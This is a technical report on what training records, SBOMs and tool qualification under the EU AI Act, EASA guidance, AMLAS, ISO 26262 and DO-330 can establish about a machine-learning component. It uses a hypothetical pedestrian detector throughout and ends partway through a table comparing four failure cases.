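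The documentation for authorities is the most detailed, but they see it only if they request it. According to *Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers the training process, the main design choices, the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, the filtering methods, the amount of computation, the training time and the energy used. Companies that build on the model get less, but they still get the type and origin of the training data, according to Annex XII as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

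Everyone else has to rely on the public summary, which must be "sufficiently detailed". The Commission published a mandatory template for it in July 2025. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) reported that the template covers public datasets, privately licensed archives and material scraped from the internet. For scraped material, providers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries.

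After a discovery like the one in LAION-5B, an investigator could search the published summaries for the dataset's name and get a list of models to examine. The summaries are much less useful for showing that a particular book or image was absent, because they don't identify individual files and leave out most of the smaller domains.

Open models are only partly exempt. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it must still publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones.

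### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as routers, smart locks and most software. It requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a common machine-readable format in the technical documentation. As adopted in 2024, the Act imposes this duty from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM, but authorities can ask for it. The Act excludes type-approved road vehicles and certified aircraft equipment, so it would not cover the van either.

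Even where the Act applies, the SBOM may contain little information about training. It has to list the product's components, including at least the top-level dependencies. The training framework ran on the supplier's machines and is not in the product. If the supplier sold the detector inside a smart doorbell, an SBOM that named the doorbell's software could satisfy the Act even if it left out the framework, the street images and the base model.

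### Official lists of minimum contents

Cybersecurity agencies have published more specific guidance, none of it binding. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, lists 17 data fields for any kind of software. They include each component's name, version, licence and digest, as well as the SBOM's author, the author's signature and the tool that generated the SBOM. The guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets. It also lets authors exclude files that are not code, so an SBOM could omit the weights and the street images.

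CISA wants the list to include indirect dependencies too, so that customers can infer that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them. This works for software that runs in the product, but it could mislead the van maker about an image library that ran only during training. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The detector does not need the library to operate in the van, so the SBOM could properly omit it even if a malicious release of the library had altered the detector's weights.

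CISA also tells authors to say whether a missing detail is unknown to them or withheld. For a model, this would distinguish a supplier that doesn't know what data its base model was trained on from one that knows but won't disclose it. CISA asks for the author's signature but leaves checks of accuracy and completeness out of scope.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has written the first joint list of SBOM elements for AI, intended to supplement the ordinary SBOM. Its 50 elements fall into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The G7 list and Annex IV have different gaps when compared with the seven entries in the pedestrian detector's training record.

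| Entry in the detector's record | AI Act, Annex IV | G7 list |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | third-party systems and how the provider used them | lineage, within the model description |
| Dataset | origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | the same, plus a digest, licence and sensitivity |
| Code commit | development steps, but no identifier | no element for the training code |
| Configuration file | main design choices | hyperparameters, as an example of model properties |
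| Container image | versions of relevant software | libraries and frameworks, within the model description |
| GPU type | computing resources used for training | only the hardware on which the system is deployed |
| Weights file | system name and version | digest and the algorithm that produced it |

The G7 list is stronger on identity. With its digests, the van maker could check whether it had the right weights, and an analyst could check whether a dataset was the one the supplier had named. The dataset entry is a little vague, though, because it specifies a digest of "the dataset file", and street-scenes is a folder of 120,000 images. The supplier would have to say how it combined the images' digests.

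The G7 entry for training covers techniques such as supervised learning or fine-tuning, with a suggested link to a model card, which can hold much of the training history. A supplier could therefore fill in every element by copying declared fields. However, one element, the generation context, records the stage of development at which the author produced the list. A value of "after build" would suggest that nobody captured the entries during training.

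The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also cautions that such a list is not enough on its own to improve security, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The group discussed including an element for a system's degree of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may cover autonomy in their own safety rules.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is more particular about formats. Its guideline is recommended rather than obligatory, according to its slides, BSI's *Technical Guideline on SBOM* (2024). In the August 2025 version, the oldest acceptable formats are CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1. The office previously accepted CycloneDX 1.5 and SPDX 2.2.1 (BSI, 2025). Both newer versions can describe models and datasets, but an SBOM can follow either format without describing them.

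| Text | Binding | Format | Outside check of the training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | from December 2027 or August 2028 | free, with an optional form for smaller companies | before sale for some systems; authorities can inspect the others |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | since August 2025 | free, except for the template for the public summary | if the authorities ask |
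| Cyber Resilience Act | from December 2027 | any common machine-readable format | none, since the SBOM need not cover training |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | no | machine-readable, no format named | none |
| CISA | no | any widely used format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX | none |

None of these texts requires a training platform to attest to the run or an auditor to repeat part of it, so a company could meet all their requirements with a record it wrote itself.

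### Aviation

Aviation authorities approve equipment before it flies, so their assessors look closely at the development process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) holds that a machine learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. It therefore wants evidence about how developers selected, labelled and protected their datasets, together with configuration control and tests of the finished model.

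EASA calls this approach learning assurance. It means planned work that gives confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The agency set out objectives for it in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The objective on configuration management tells developers to apply the usual disciplines of aircraft software to everything the learning process produces:

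- identify each item and give it a version
- freeze approved sets of versions, known as baselines
- control changes and report problems
- make results reproducible
- archive the items and be able to retrieve them later

These items include the datasets behind the frozen model and the tools that transformed the data. A supplier that kept the detector's seven entries, the filtering script and the raw frames under version control would have most of the material. It would also need an approval process, since a version-control system stores unauthorised changes as well as authorised ones. Two runs of the same training procedure usually give slightly different weights, so the developer has to state whether it means to reproduce the weights file, the performance or only the procedure.

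The records matter because the rest of the argument refers to them. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers must define the operating conditions in which the model has to work, and that this definition guides how they select, collect and prepare the data. If the detector were an aircraft system, its developer would have to list darkness as an operating condition and show which images covered it, which would make the 1,800 night images hard to overlook in a review.

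EASA is turning this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency accepted comments for three months and planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still described the specifications as proposed. It had published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June.

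Industry has also been writing its own standard. A joint committee of the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing ARP6983/ED-324, which describes a process for developing and approving aircraft products that contain machine learning. The drafts concentrate on models that finish training before they enter service and do not change afterwards, which suits a fixed training record. The document was still a draft in 2025, and EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention it. A developer who plans to use it should confirm its current status and agree with the authority beforehand that following it will count as evidence.

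### Where AMLAS puts training records

A safety case has to show the assessor which document supports which claim, so a list of required documents is not enough. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a widely used method for this. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces documents and a piece of the argument that links them to claims.

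In the data stage, the developer writes and justifies requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a pedestrian detector, a relevance requirement might be that the images come from cameras at the same height as the van's camera, and a completeness requirement might cover rain and darkness. The developer then records in a data generation log how it collected and processed the images, and separately checks whether the resulting data meets the requirements.

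During the training stage, the team keeps a model development log of important decisions and the reasons for them, such as why it chose a certain type of network or certain hyperparameters. In the argument, this log supports the claim that the team developed the model appropriately. Test results support the separate claim that the model meets its safety requirements. Under AMLAS, the testers also keep a set of verification data from the developers and record how they did so.

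An experiment tracker supplies only part of these logs. The supplier's tracker can show that the learning rate was 0.0005, but an assessor using AMLAS would also want to know which other values the supplier tried and why it chose this one. If the shipped detector was the best of twenty runs, the log should record that too. AMLAS doesn't prescribe an ML-BOM, a signature or any particular tool, so the assessor still has to decide how far to trust the logs.

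### A short argument for the pedestrian detector

The van maker could arrange its argument about the detector as follows. The words on the right show the main kind of evidence for each claim. "The detector" here means the converted file with digest f02b95, because that is the one in the vans.

```
In the vans' delivery area, by day and after dark, the detector
misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within braking distance
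├── A  The vans run the file that the testers used      record
├── B  That file misses fewer than 1 in 1,000           testing
│   └── C  No test scene was in the training data       record, data review
├── D  The training images suit the routes and hours    data review
│   ├── E  The analyst reviewed the images that
│   │      the training run used                        record
│   └── F  The annotators drew the boxes correctly      data review
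└── G  No software fault in training or conversion
       made the detector unsafe                         testing, tool qualification
```

The training record is most useful for checking claims A and E. For A, the van maker compares the digest of the tested file with the digest of the file in the vehicle. If the testers used the supplier's original weights, c41d7e, then A is false, and the signed conversion link shows only which file came from which. The simplest remedy is to test the converted file. For E, the analyst compares the digest of the images under review with 2f96b0, the dataset digest in the training platform's attestation for the run.

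Claim B needs to be supported by test scenes. No errors on 3,000 independent night scenes would be enough to support it after dark. The van maker would need about as many daytime scenes, and more if it wanted separate figures for rain or for children.

To support claim C, the record would have to list every training image, including those used to train the base model, whose publisher may not have disclosed them. The analyst would then have to search for near-copies, which have different digests. The van maker can avoid most of this work by filming its test scenes after it receives the digest of the weights, because training could not have used scenes that had not yet been filmed.

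Claim D fails on the evidence so far. The record led the analyst to street-scenes 3.2, which has too few night images for the vans' evening deliveries. Good results on claim B would make this failure less serious but would not remove it. With so few night images, the detector may have learned little about rare cases such as a person in dark clothes beside a parked car, and 3,000 random scenes may include hardly any of them. The van maker could test such cases deliberately or ask the supplier to retrain with the 30,000 additional night images. Retraining would change every digest from the weights onwards, and the testers would have to repeat their work on the new file.

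For claim F, someone has to look at a sample of the images. The record includes the labelling instructions, so the reviewer can check the boxes against them. Claim G concerns the training framework and the conversion program. The record lists their versions, so the van maker can look up known faults, but it is not evidence that the software worked correctly.

### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a much fuller argument of this kind, from an aviation research project. The system uses a camera and neural networks to find and read airport signs. The researchers had previously developed a version for level D, one of aviation's lower safety levels, and wanted to reach level C, which applies when a failure could have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects.

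The stricter level is difficult for neural networks to meet. In ordinary aircraft software, a developer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it and show that tests have exercised those lines, but nobody can trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway sign in rain" to particular weights. The team therefore trained two dissimilar networks on separate datasets, so that a weakness in one network or its data would be less likely to appear in the other.

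It kept the code and datasets under version control with Git and DVC, and tagged the images with the data requirements they helped meet. The tags link requirements to images, much as traceability links requirements to code. An assessor can select a requirement, see which images are supposed to satisfy it and judge whether there are enough. If the pedestrian detector's supplier had tagged its images for darkness, a count would have revealed the shortage before training.

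Version control and tagging help most with certification objectives about configuration and traceability. They could not have replaced the argument based on two dissimilar networks, because even a perfect history of a dataset does not show what an individual weight does.

The records still support that architectural argument indirectly. The case for two networks is weaker if their datasets overlap, and DVC's lists of file digests let an assessor check whether the same image is in both. The assessor would need another method to find near-copies, or a labelling mistake that the same instructions caused in both datasets.

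The case study shows how a team can organise the evidence, but it is a research example, not an approved aircraft system. If both networks in its architecture depend on the same training framework, a silent fault in that framework could damage both in the same way. The training records would list the same framework version for both networks, so an assessor could see the shared dependency but not whether the framework had a fault.

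## What tool qualification establishes about a training tool

Claim G in the van maker's argument is that no software fault in training or conversion made the detector unsafe, so it also has to cover faults nobody has noticed. Silent bugs are very hard to notice. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that they cause no crash, and that no universal test can separate right results from wrong ones, because the right result depends on the function, its input and how a program calls it.

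Safety engineers use tool qualification to deal with unknown tool faults. They try to show that, in a stated use, the tool is unlikely to introduce or miss an error that nothing else would catch. *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from the test-tool maker LDRA, gives two ways to do this, which are to show that the tool makes few errors or that its errors cannot affect safety.

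According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021), a tool is qualified only for a specific application, and its user is responsible for the qualification even if the tool's maker supplies the documents. A training tool qualified for fine-tuning detectors on four GPUs would need another assessment before the supplier used it on sixty-four. A qualified training tool will also fit a model to wrong labels as readily as to correct ones.

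The pedestrian detector's trainer consists of the supplier's training program, the framework and the libraries they call. Somebody else's trainer produced the public base model. The supplier cannot qualify that trainer, so the van maker has to rely on testing to catch any errors it introduced.

### How car and aircraft standards classify a tool

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with tools in Part 8. The user first decides whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one there. If it could not, the tool impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. The user then rates the chance that something would prevent or detect the malfunction and its wrong output. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains, TD1 stands for a high degree of confidence, TD2 for a medium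 degree and TD3 for everything else. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A higher TCL means the tool needs more evidence, not that it has earned more confidence. Siemens points out that the level also depends on the process step in which the company uses the tool. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) gives the example of a simulator, which is TI1 if engineers use it for quick checks and repeat every test on the real hardware, but TI2 if some simulated results count as final.

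At TCL2 or TCL3, the user can choose from four qualification methods:

- **Increased confidence from use:** show that the tool has worked reliably for the same purpose under similar conditions.
- **Evaluation of the development process:** examine how the tool's maker specified, built and tested it.
- **Validation:** test the tool against its requirements for the stated use.
- **Development to a safety standard:** show that the maker followed such a standard when writing the tool.

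The choice of method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. According to a table from the compiler maker TASKING, the standard highly recommends the first two methods for ASIL A and B and the last two for ASIL D. At ASIL C, the recommendation depends on the TCL. The large open-source training frameworks were not written to a safety standard, so at ASIL D the supplier would mostly have to rely on validation.

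In aviation, two documents share the work. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, determines which tools need qualification and how strictly, and DO-330 lists what the user and the tool's maker have to do at each tool qualification level (TQL). Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that other industries can use DO-330 too if they define their own criteria. The aviation criteria combine with the software's level, from A (most critical) to D:

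| Criterion | What a tool error could do | Example, if the detector were an aircraft system | TQL at levels A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put an error into the aircraft software | the trainer | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | leave an error undetected, when the developer also uses the tool's result to justify skipping other work | a label checker whose result replaces some later tests | 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| 3 | leave an error undetected | a program that scores the detector on test images | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

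At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers must also check that the tool's design correctly identifies the external components it relies on, such as routines for managing files and allocating memory. At TQL-1, the strictest level, tests must exercise the functions of those components. These requirements would be a heavy burden for a training tool that depends on hundreds of packages.

Both schemes exempt a tool from qualification if other work reliably catches its errors. In ISO 26262, the exemption comes from a TD1 rating. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) restates the aviation rule that a tool needs qualification when a developer relies on its output without fully verifying it. Aircraft developers commonly use the exemption for compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, and thoroughly test the compiled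 program instead of qualifying the compiler.

### Does testing the weights verify the trainer?

The detector's trainer is clearly TI2, because an error in training can end up in the weights and therefore the van. If the detector were used in an aircraft, the trainer would fall under criterion 1. The rest of the classification depends on whether testing the finished weights counts as verifying the trainer's output.

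Published classifications of training tools disagree. Guo first rates a trainer for a traffic light classifier TD3, arguing that it is "almost impossible" to judge the model by examining it or by watching it work in an application. Guo later rates a trainer TCL3 when its user trains on 500 images and tests on another 500, but suggests that many more images would bring it to TD1 and therefore TCL1. It is hard to see how more testing would earn the best rating if testing cannot show whether a model is correct. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) rate the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow TCL1 in a lane detection example, because the project uses both and tests its models extensively.

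The case for counting the tests is that they measure what matters, which is how reliably the detector finds pedestrians. If it is reliable enough, a rounding fault in the framework has done no harm. Testing on more scenes gives stronger evidence of reliability. A detector that makes no mistakes on 500 independent scenes could still miss about 1 pedestrian in 170, at 95% confidence, compared with 1 in 1,000 after the van maker's 3,000 scenes.

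A fault in a training tool can go unnoticed because the detector it produces is allowed to make some mistakes. In ordinary software, a single wrong result from a correct test proves that something is broken. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), Werling, Faller and colleagues describe how BMW developed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. They explain that no current perception system can detect every pedestrian, and they consider ISO 26262's approach of resolving every identified error unsuitable for such systems. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the tester cannot tell whether the training tool malfunctioned or the detector has reached its limits.

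Suppose the framework silently drops the smallest bounding boxes, and the detector therefore misses every small child who is mostly hidden behind a parked car. If 1 encounter in 2,000 involves such a child, a random set of 3,000 test scenes has a 22% chance of containing none. Even if the testers see one miss, the detector may still meet its requirement of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The testers would then have correctly verified the average miss rate, but the fault introduced by the framework would remain in every van.

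Testing can do better if the testers look for such cases. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop sign detector. People outside the development team supply the test images and include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and for confidence that it has no unintended functions or properties. An average score supports the first much better than the second.

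The van maker could reasonably claim TD1 for faults that make the detector worse everywhere, since almost any test would reveal them. For faults confined to rare situations, it could claim TD2 at most, and only with tests aimed at those situations. If it tests only on random scenes, TD3 is the safer rating, which puts the trainer at TCL3. The conversion program is easier to check than the trainer because the van maker can run the original and converted files on the same images and compare their outputs, whereas there is no reference copy of the correct weights to compare a trainer's results against.

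The aviation rules distinguish more sharply between cases where testing the model may be enough and cases where the training tool probably needs qualification. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that testing a model can meet most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for programmers to write code from. Testing does not establish traceability from requirements to weights, or coverage (whether the tests have exercised every part). DO-178C does not require either at level D, so testing might be enough to exempt the trainer from qualification. It requires both at level C, where the trainer would probably need qualification at TQL-3.

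### Using two trainers, or watching one

Instead of qualifying a trainer, a developer can try to catch its errors by other means. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, trained one network in MATLAB and the other in PyTorch, so that a fault in one framework would be unlikely to affect both. A monitor compares the two answers and withholds the result if the networks name different signs or place them too far apart. This lets each network count as level D within a level C system. A van would need a different response to disagreement, because withholding a detection when only one network sees a pedestrian would be dangerous.

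The separation may also be incomplete, since different frameworks often call the same GPU libraries from NVIDIA. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them detect somebody. If the failures are independent, the estimated chance that the vehicle fails to react is about 1 in 90,000, and confirming this by testing the whole system would take roughly 100 times as much data. If one faulty framework had trained the networks for all three sensors, the sensors could miss the same pedestrian, and the estimate would be far too low.

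A developer can also monitor the training itself. TrainCheck, a research tool, learns regular patterns from training runs considered good and reports when a new run departs from them. According to *torchtest2* (2026), it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one iteration, but with only 20 errors the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. TrainCheck might also learn a fault as normal if the earlier runs had it too. If the supplier used TrainCheck to justify a better rating for the trainer, TrainCheck would need its own classification, because it could miss an error.

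### Proposals for training tools

*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) argues that aviation should extend its qualification criteria to tools that manage data and train models. It reviews how DO-330 and DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, classify tools, and compares this with how developers build machine learning systems. It proposes the extension because of the gap in traceability and coverage. If nobody can trace a requirement to a weight in the finished model, better evidence about the tools used along the way could make up for part of that gap.

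The runway sign team treats datasets as high-level requirements because they directly define how the system behaves. On that view, a script that wrongly deletes night images, like the one that filtered out the darkest street images, changes the requirements, and the trainer then correctly implements the changed version. A strict reader of criterion 1 might still conclude that such a script cannot insert an error into the software, because its output is a set of images that never goes into the vehicle. The proposal would close this gap in criterion 1.

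For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a clause of about five pages on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. It covers frameworks, tools that support the safety life cycle, and principles for training and evaluating models from data. The document tailors or extends ISO 26262. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* takes this to mean that ISO 26262's tool rules apply directly, so companies must classify their training platforms and qualify any at TCL2 or TCL3. Validas sells qualification services and has an interest in this reading, but the reading fits the scope of ISO 26262, which Guo also applies to AI tools.

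The scope published by ISO excludes guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. If the annotation firm had a neural network draw the boxes and asked people to correct them, the supplier would have to use the general rules to decide how far to trust that network.

### What a qualification file contains

ISO 26262 calls for a report that classifies the tool and, where necessary, a second report on its qualification. For DO-330, LDRA supplies four documents: a qualification plan, the operational requirements (what the user needs the tool to do), a verification plan with test cases and expected results, and a summary of what the user did and found. The table below combines the usual contents of these documents and compares them with the pedestrian detector's training record.

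| Entry in the qualification file | Example for the trainer | Also in the training record? |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases | fine-tuning an object detector on labelled street images | partly: the record describes one run |
| Classification, with reasons | TI2, TD3, therefore TCL3 | no |
| Version | the framework and every library it calls | yes |
| Configuration | permitted settings and their ranges | partly: the values used in one run |
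| Operating environment | container image, GPU type and driver | yes |
| Required functions | every labelled box contributes to the measured error | no |
| Known faults and workarounds | a setting to avoid on several GPUs | no, but the version helps find them |
| Tests with expected results | removing one small box must change the measured error | no |

The two documents overlap most in identifying software and machines. An assessor can therefore check that the supplier trained the detector with the framework version in the qualification file, on the same kind of machine and within the permitted settings. If the supplier has updated the framework since the tests, the file describes a different tool. For aircraft tools qualified under the older rules, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an impact analysis whenever the tool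 or its operating environment changes.

The tests are the hardest part to write for a trainer, because nobody knows in advance which weights it should produce. Testers can still check smaller steps whose results they know. For the dropped boxes, they could give the trainer a single image with one very small pedestrian, measure the error, delete the box and measure the error again. If the two values are the same, the trainer is not using the box. *torchtest2* automates similar checks before training starts, such as whether the weights change and whether one example in a batch affects the result for another. Its developers tested it by planting silent bugs in working models and counting how many it detected. A supplier could plant faults in its own trainer in the same way to find out which ones its tests would catch.

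## Whether provenance can replace tool qualification

Qualifying the pedestrian detector's trainer would be slow and expensive. The supplier might point to its training record, with its digests and signed attestations, and ask why the van maker wants anything more. Its argument could go like this:

1. Tool qualification guards against tool errors that nothing else would catch.
2. A full record lets other people trace the detector's history, repeat the run and check the result.
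3. A tool needs no qualification if other work checks its output.
4. A full record therefore makes it unnecessary to qualify the trainer.

The first and third steps are published positions. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* describes two ways to keep tool errors out of a safety-critical system: verify the tool's output by hand or use a qualified tool. Validas applies the same idea to machine learning and classifies many training tools as TCL1, where ISO 26262 requires no qualification, provided that robust, independent checks would catch their errors. The second step combines claims that people make separately for training records and reproducible software builds. Neither source draws the conclusion, which is a reconstruction of what a supplier could argue by joining these claims.

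The nearest published practice comes from the software company Codethink. Albertella describes its Deterministic Construction Service, which tracks every input to a software build, including the tools and the environment they run in. The service runs the build twice and compares the resulting files. Any difference means some input may not have been controlled. Once the results match reliably, developers may not need to retest a program after changing compilers if the new compiler produces exactly the same program as the old one.

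Codethink used this property to avoid some retesting, but it still had the service qualified. The certification company Exida assessed it under ISO 26262's tool rules, and Codethink received a certificate covering software up to ASIL D. In the related Eclipse Trustable Software Framework, provenance is also only part of the evidence. Business Wire lists it as one of six tenets, alongside construction, changes, expectations, results and confidence.

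### How much silent tool faults matter

A supplier could reasonably skip qualification, with or without a provenance record, if unnoticed faults in training software almost never affected a model. *The Challenge of Reproducible ML* (Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam, 2021) provides some evidence that this is the case. The researchers trained models with builds of PyTorch from just before and just after individual bug fixes, controlling the random seeds and the data. They found no evidence that the bugs changed the models' performance, although they describe their dataset as limited. An average score can also hide a fault that affects only a few kinds of input.

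*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released language models, where silent faults are more likely. The system found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed a check for stable training.

In one case, the software loaded the model gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. Because the matrices were square, checking their shape could not reveal the swap. Training started with an error of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the error then fell as usual, and the run passed.

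*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports for Keras and identified 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one of them, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. The study relied on user reports, so it could not count silent bugs that nobody had noticed.

None of these studies estimates how likely a fault is to damage a particular detector. Fine-tuning an established detector is probably less risky than working with new language models, which use unusual layers and file formats. Still, the faults are common enough that the van maker can't assume its supplier's software is free of them.

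### Repeating the run can repeat the fault

The second step is right that a good training record makes it easier to repeat a run. But an auditor who follows the record uses the same software, so the rerun repeats any fault in that software, even if the weights match. Codethink's comparison has the same limit, since a faulty compiler can produce two identical faulty programs.

Moving the rerun to different hardware can still miss many bugs in a deep learning library. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, and comparing results between a CPU and a GPU would have missed 96% of them. Many such bugs are mistakes in the library's logic, which is the same on both.

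To catch faults like these, the auditor needs a reference that does not come from the software under test. Wen and colleagues require such a reference. For example, they compare one training step with the model developer's implementation and separately recompute weight updates at higher precision. They acknowledge that the first comparison would miss a bug if the framework also ran the developer's code.

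A record can also list settings that the software never applied. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, fine-tuned a small language model on clinical questions using two independently written sets of training software. One of the faults they found was a numerical precision option that one program read and then ignored. A tracker that copied this option from the configuration would have recorded the precision the engineer requested, not the one the run used. An auditor could determine the precision used by inspecting the numbers inside the computation.

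### The checks carry the third step

The case for exempting the trainer from qualification is only as strong as the checks on its output. A training record can help people make those checks but cannot replace them. The van maker could learn a good deal about the detector by testing the weights thoroughly, even without any training history. If it had a perfect history but never tested the weights, nobody would have examined the trainer's output.

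A supplier that relies on checks must also show that the checking tools work. Validas puts verification tools and data tools at TCL3, because an error in a verification tool can hide a defect in the model. A supplier that avoids qualifying the training software may therefore have to qualify the program that scores the detector.

No set of checks can cover every input, and a fault may affect only scenes the testers did not think of. Checks also miss faults that don't affect what they measure. In the gpt-oss-20b example, comparing the starting error with the expected value would have revealed the fault immediately, but the check for stable training did not include that comparison.

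The supplier can reasonably reply that the record identifies the exact weights that were tested. Even excellent tests of the original weights provide little assurance if the vans run the converted file.

This is a strong reason to include digests in the safety case, but the argument still fails. To show that the vans run the tested file, the van maker needs only the digests of the tested and installed files, not the training history. Matching digests also cannot make up for scenes that the testers left out.

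*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for justifying confidence in how developers built a machine learning component. The template has separate claims about the algorithm, the data, the training process, and the platform and tools. The claim about the platform and tools needs its own supporting argument. The supplier's provenance record could help with the claims about data and process while providing almost no support for the claim about tools.

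### A worked example: the missing night images

Suppose the supplier adds 30,000 night images to address the shortage, so street-scenes 3.3 has 150,000 images, including 31,800 taken at night. The supplier then retrains the detector on the testing laboratory's platform.

The training program opens the images with a library that skips blank pictures, such as those from a covered camera. The library treats a picture as blank if its average brightness is below 3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255. In release 5.1, a programmer mistypes this limit as 30. The library now skips 31,000 of the night images without a warning and draws another image at random to replace each one. The results at each stage look like this:

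```
150,000 files in storage      dataset digest matches
150,000 files opened          storage log complete
119,000 images accepted       31,000 night images skipped
64 images in each batch       number of adjustments as expected
weights file written          digest and signature valid
```

The laboratory's attestation correctly records that the job received street-scenes 3.3 and produced the new weights file. The library had to open each picture to measure its brightness, so even the storage log shows access to every file. An auditor who repeats part of the run in the same container will skip the same pictures and get nearly the same weights. Although the supplier added 30,000 night images, only about 0.7% of the images that reach the model show streets at night, less than half the share in version 3.2.

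The fault would have been easier to find if the library had skipped the images without replacing them. Each pass through the data would then have taken 1,860 training steps instead of 2,344, and an engineer could have noticed the difference in the tracker. A record of which images reached the model would expose the fault in either case, but most records instead list the files given to the program.

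The memorization test by Choi and colleagues might also expose the fault, since the missing images make up about 21% of the dataset. The test may need changes before it works on a detector.

Qualification would catch the fault if the tool's requirements included passing every valid image to the model. A tester could give the loader twenty numbered images, ten of them dark, and check which numbers came out. But someone would have to think to include dark images. A supplier that had qualified release 5.0 would also have to notice that the laboratory's container had moved to 5.1, which it could learn from the training record.

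The van maker's own tests are likely to expose the fault if they include enough night scenes. Suppose the testers film 3,000 scenes by day and 3,000 at night, and the detector misses 45 pedestrians in the night scenes, far above the limit of 1 in 1,000. The tests do not identify the cause, so without a record the supplier might respond by collecting more night images. The record shows that the dataset already had 31,800, which gives engineers a reason to examine the software.

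Suppose the scoring program also opens its pictures with release 5.1. It skips most of the night scenes, replaces them with daytime scenes, and reports an excellent score on "6,000 scenes". The same mistake has damaged both the detector and the test that should have revealed the damage. To guard against this, the testers could take a few night scenes with correct detections, delete one detection from the results, and check that the score falls. Validas similarly recommends constructing cases with known answers to confirm that a program calculates accuracy correctly.

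### Four failures and the evidence that could catch them

The table compares four ways a detector can go wrong. The first is the skipped images. In the second, an engineer leaves an old path in the configuration and the program trains on version 3.2. In the third, somebody changes the weights after the laboratory has signed them. In the fourth, an attacker removes the boxes around every pedestrian in a yellow coat before anyone signs the dataset.

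| Failure | Model signature | Platform attestation | Qualifying the trainer | Testing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library skips night images | no | no, but it can identify the container | yes, if the test cases include dark images | yes, with enough night scenes and a sound scoring program |
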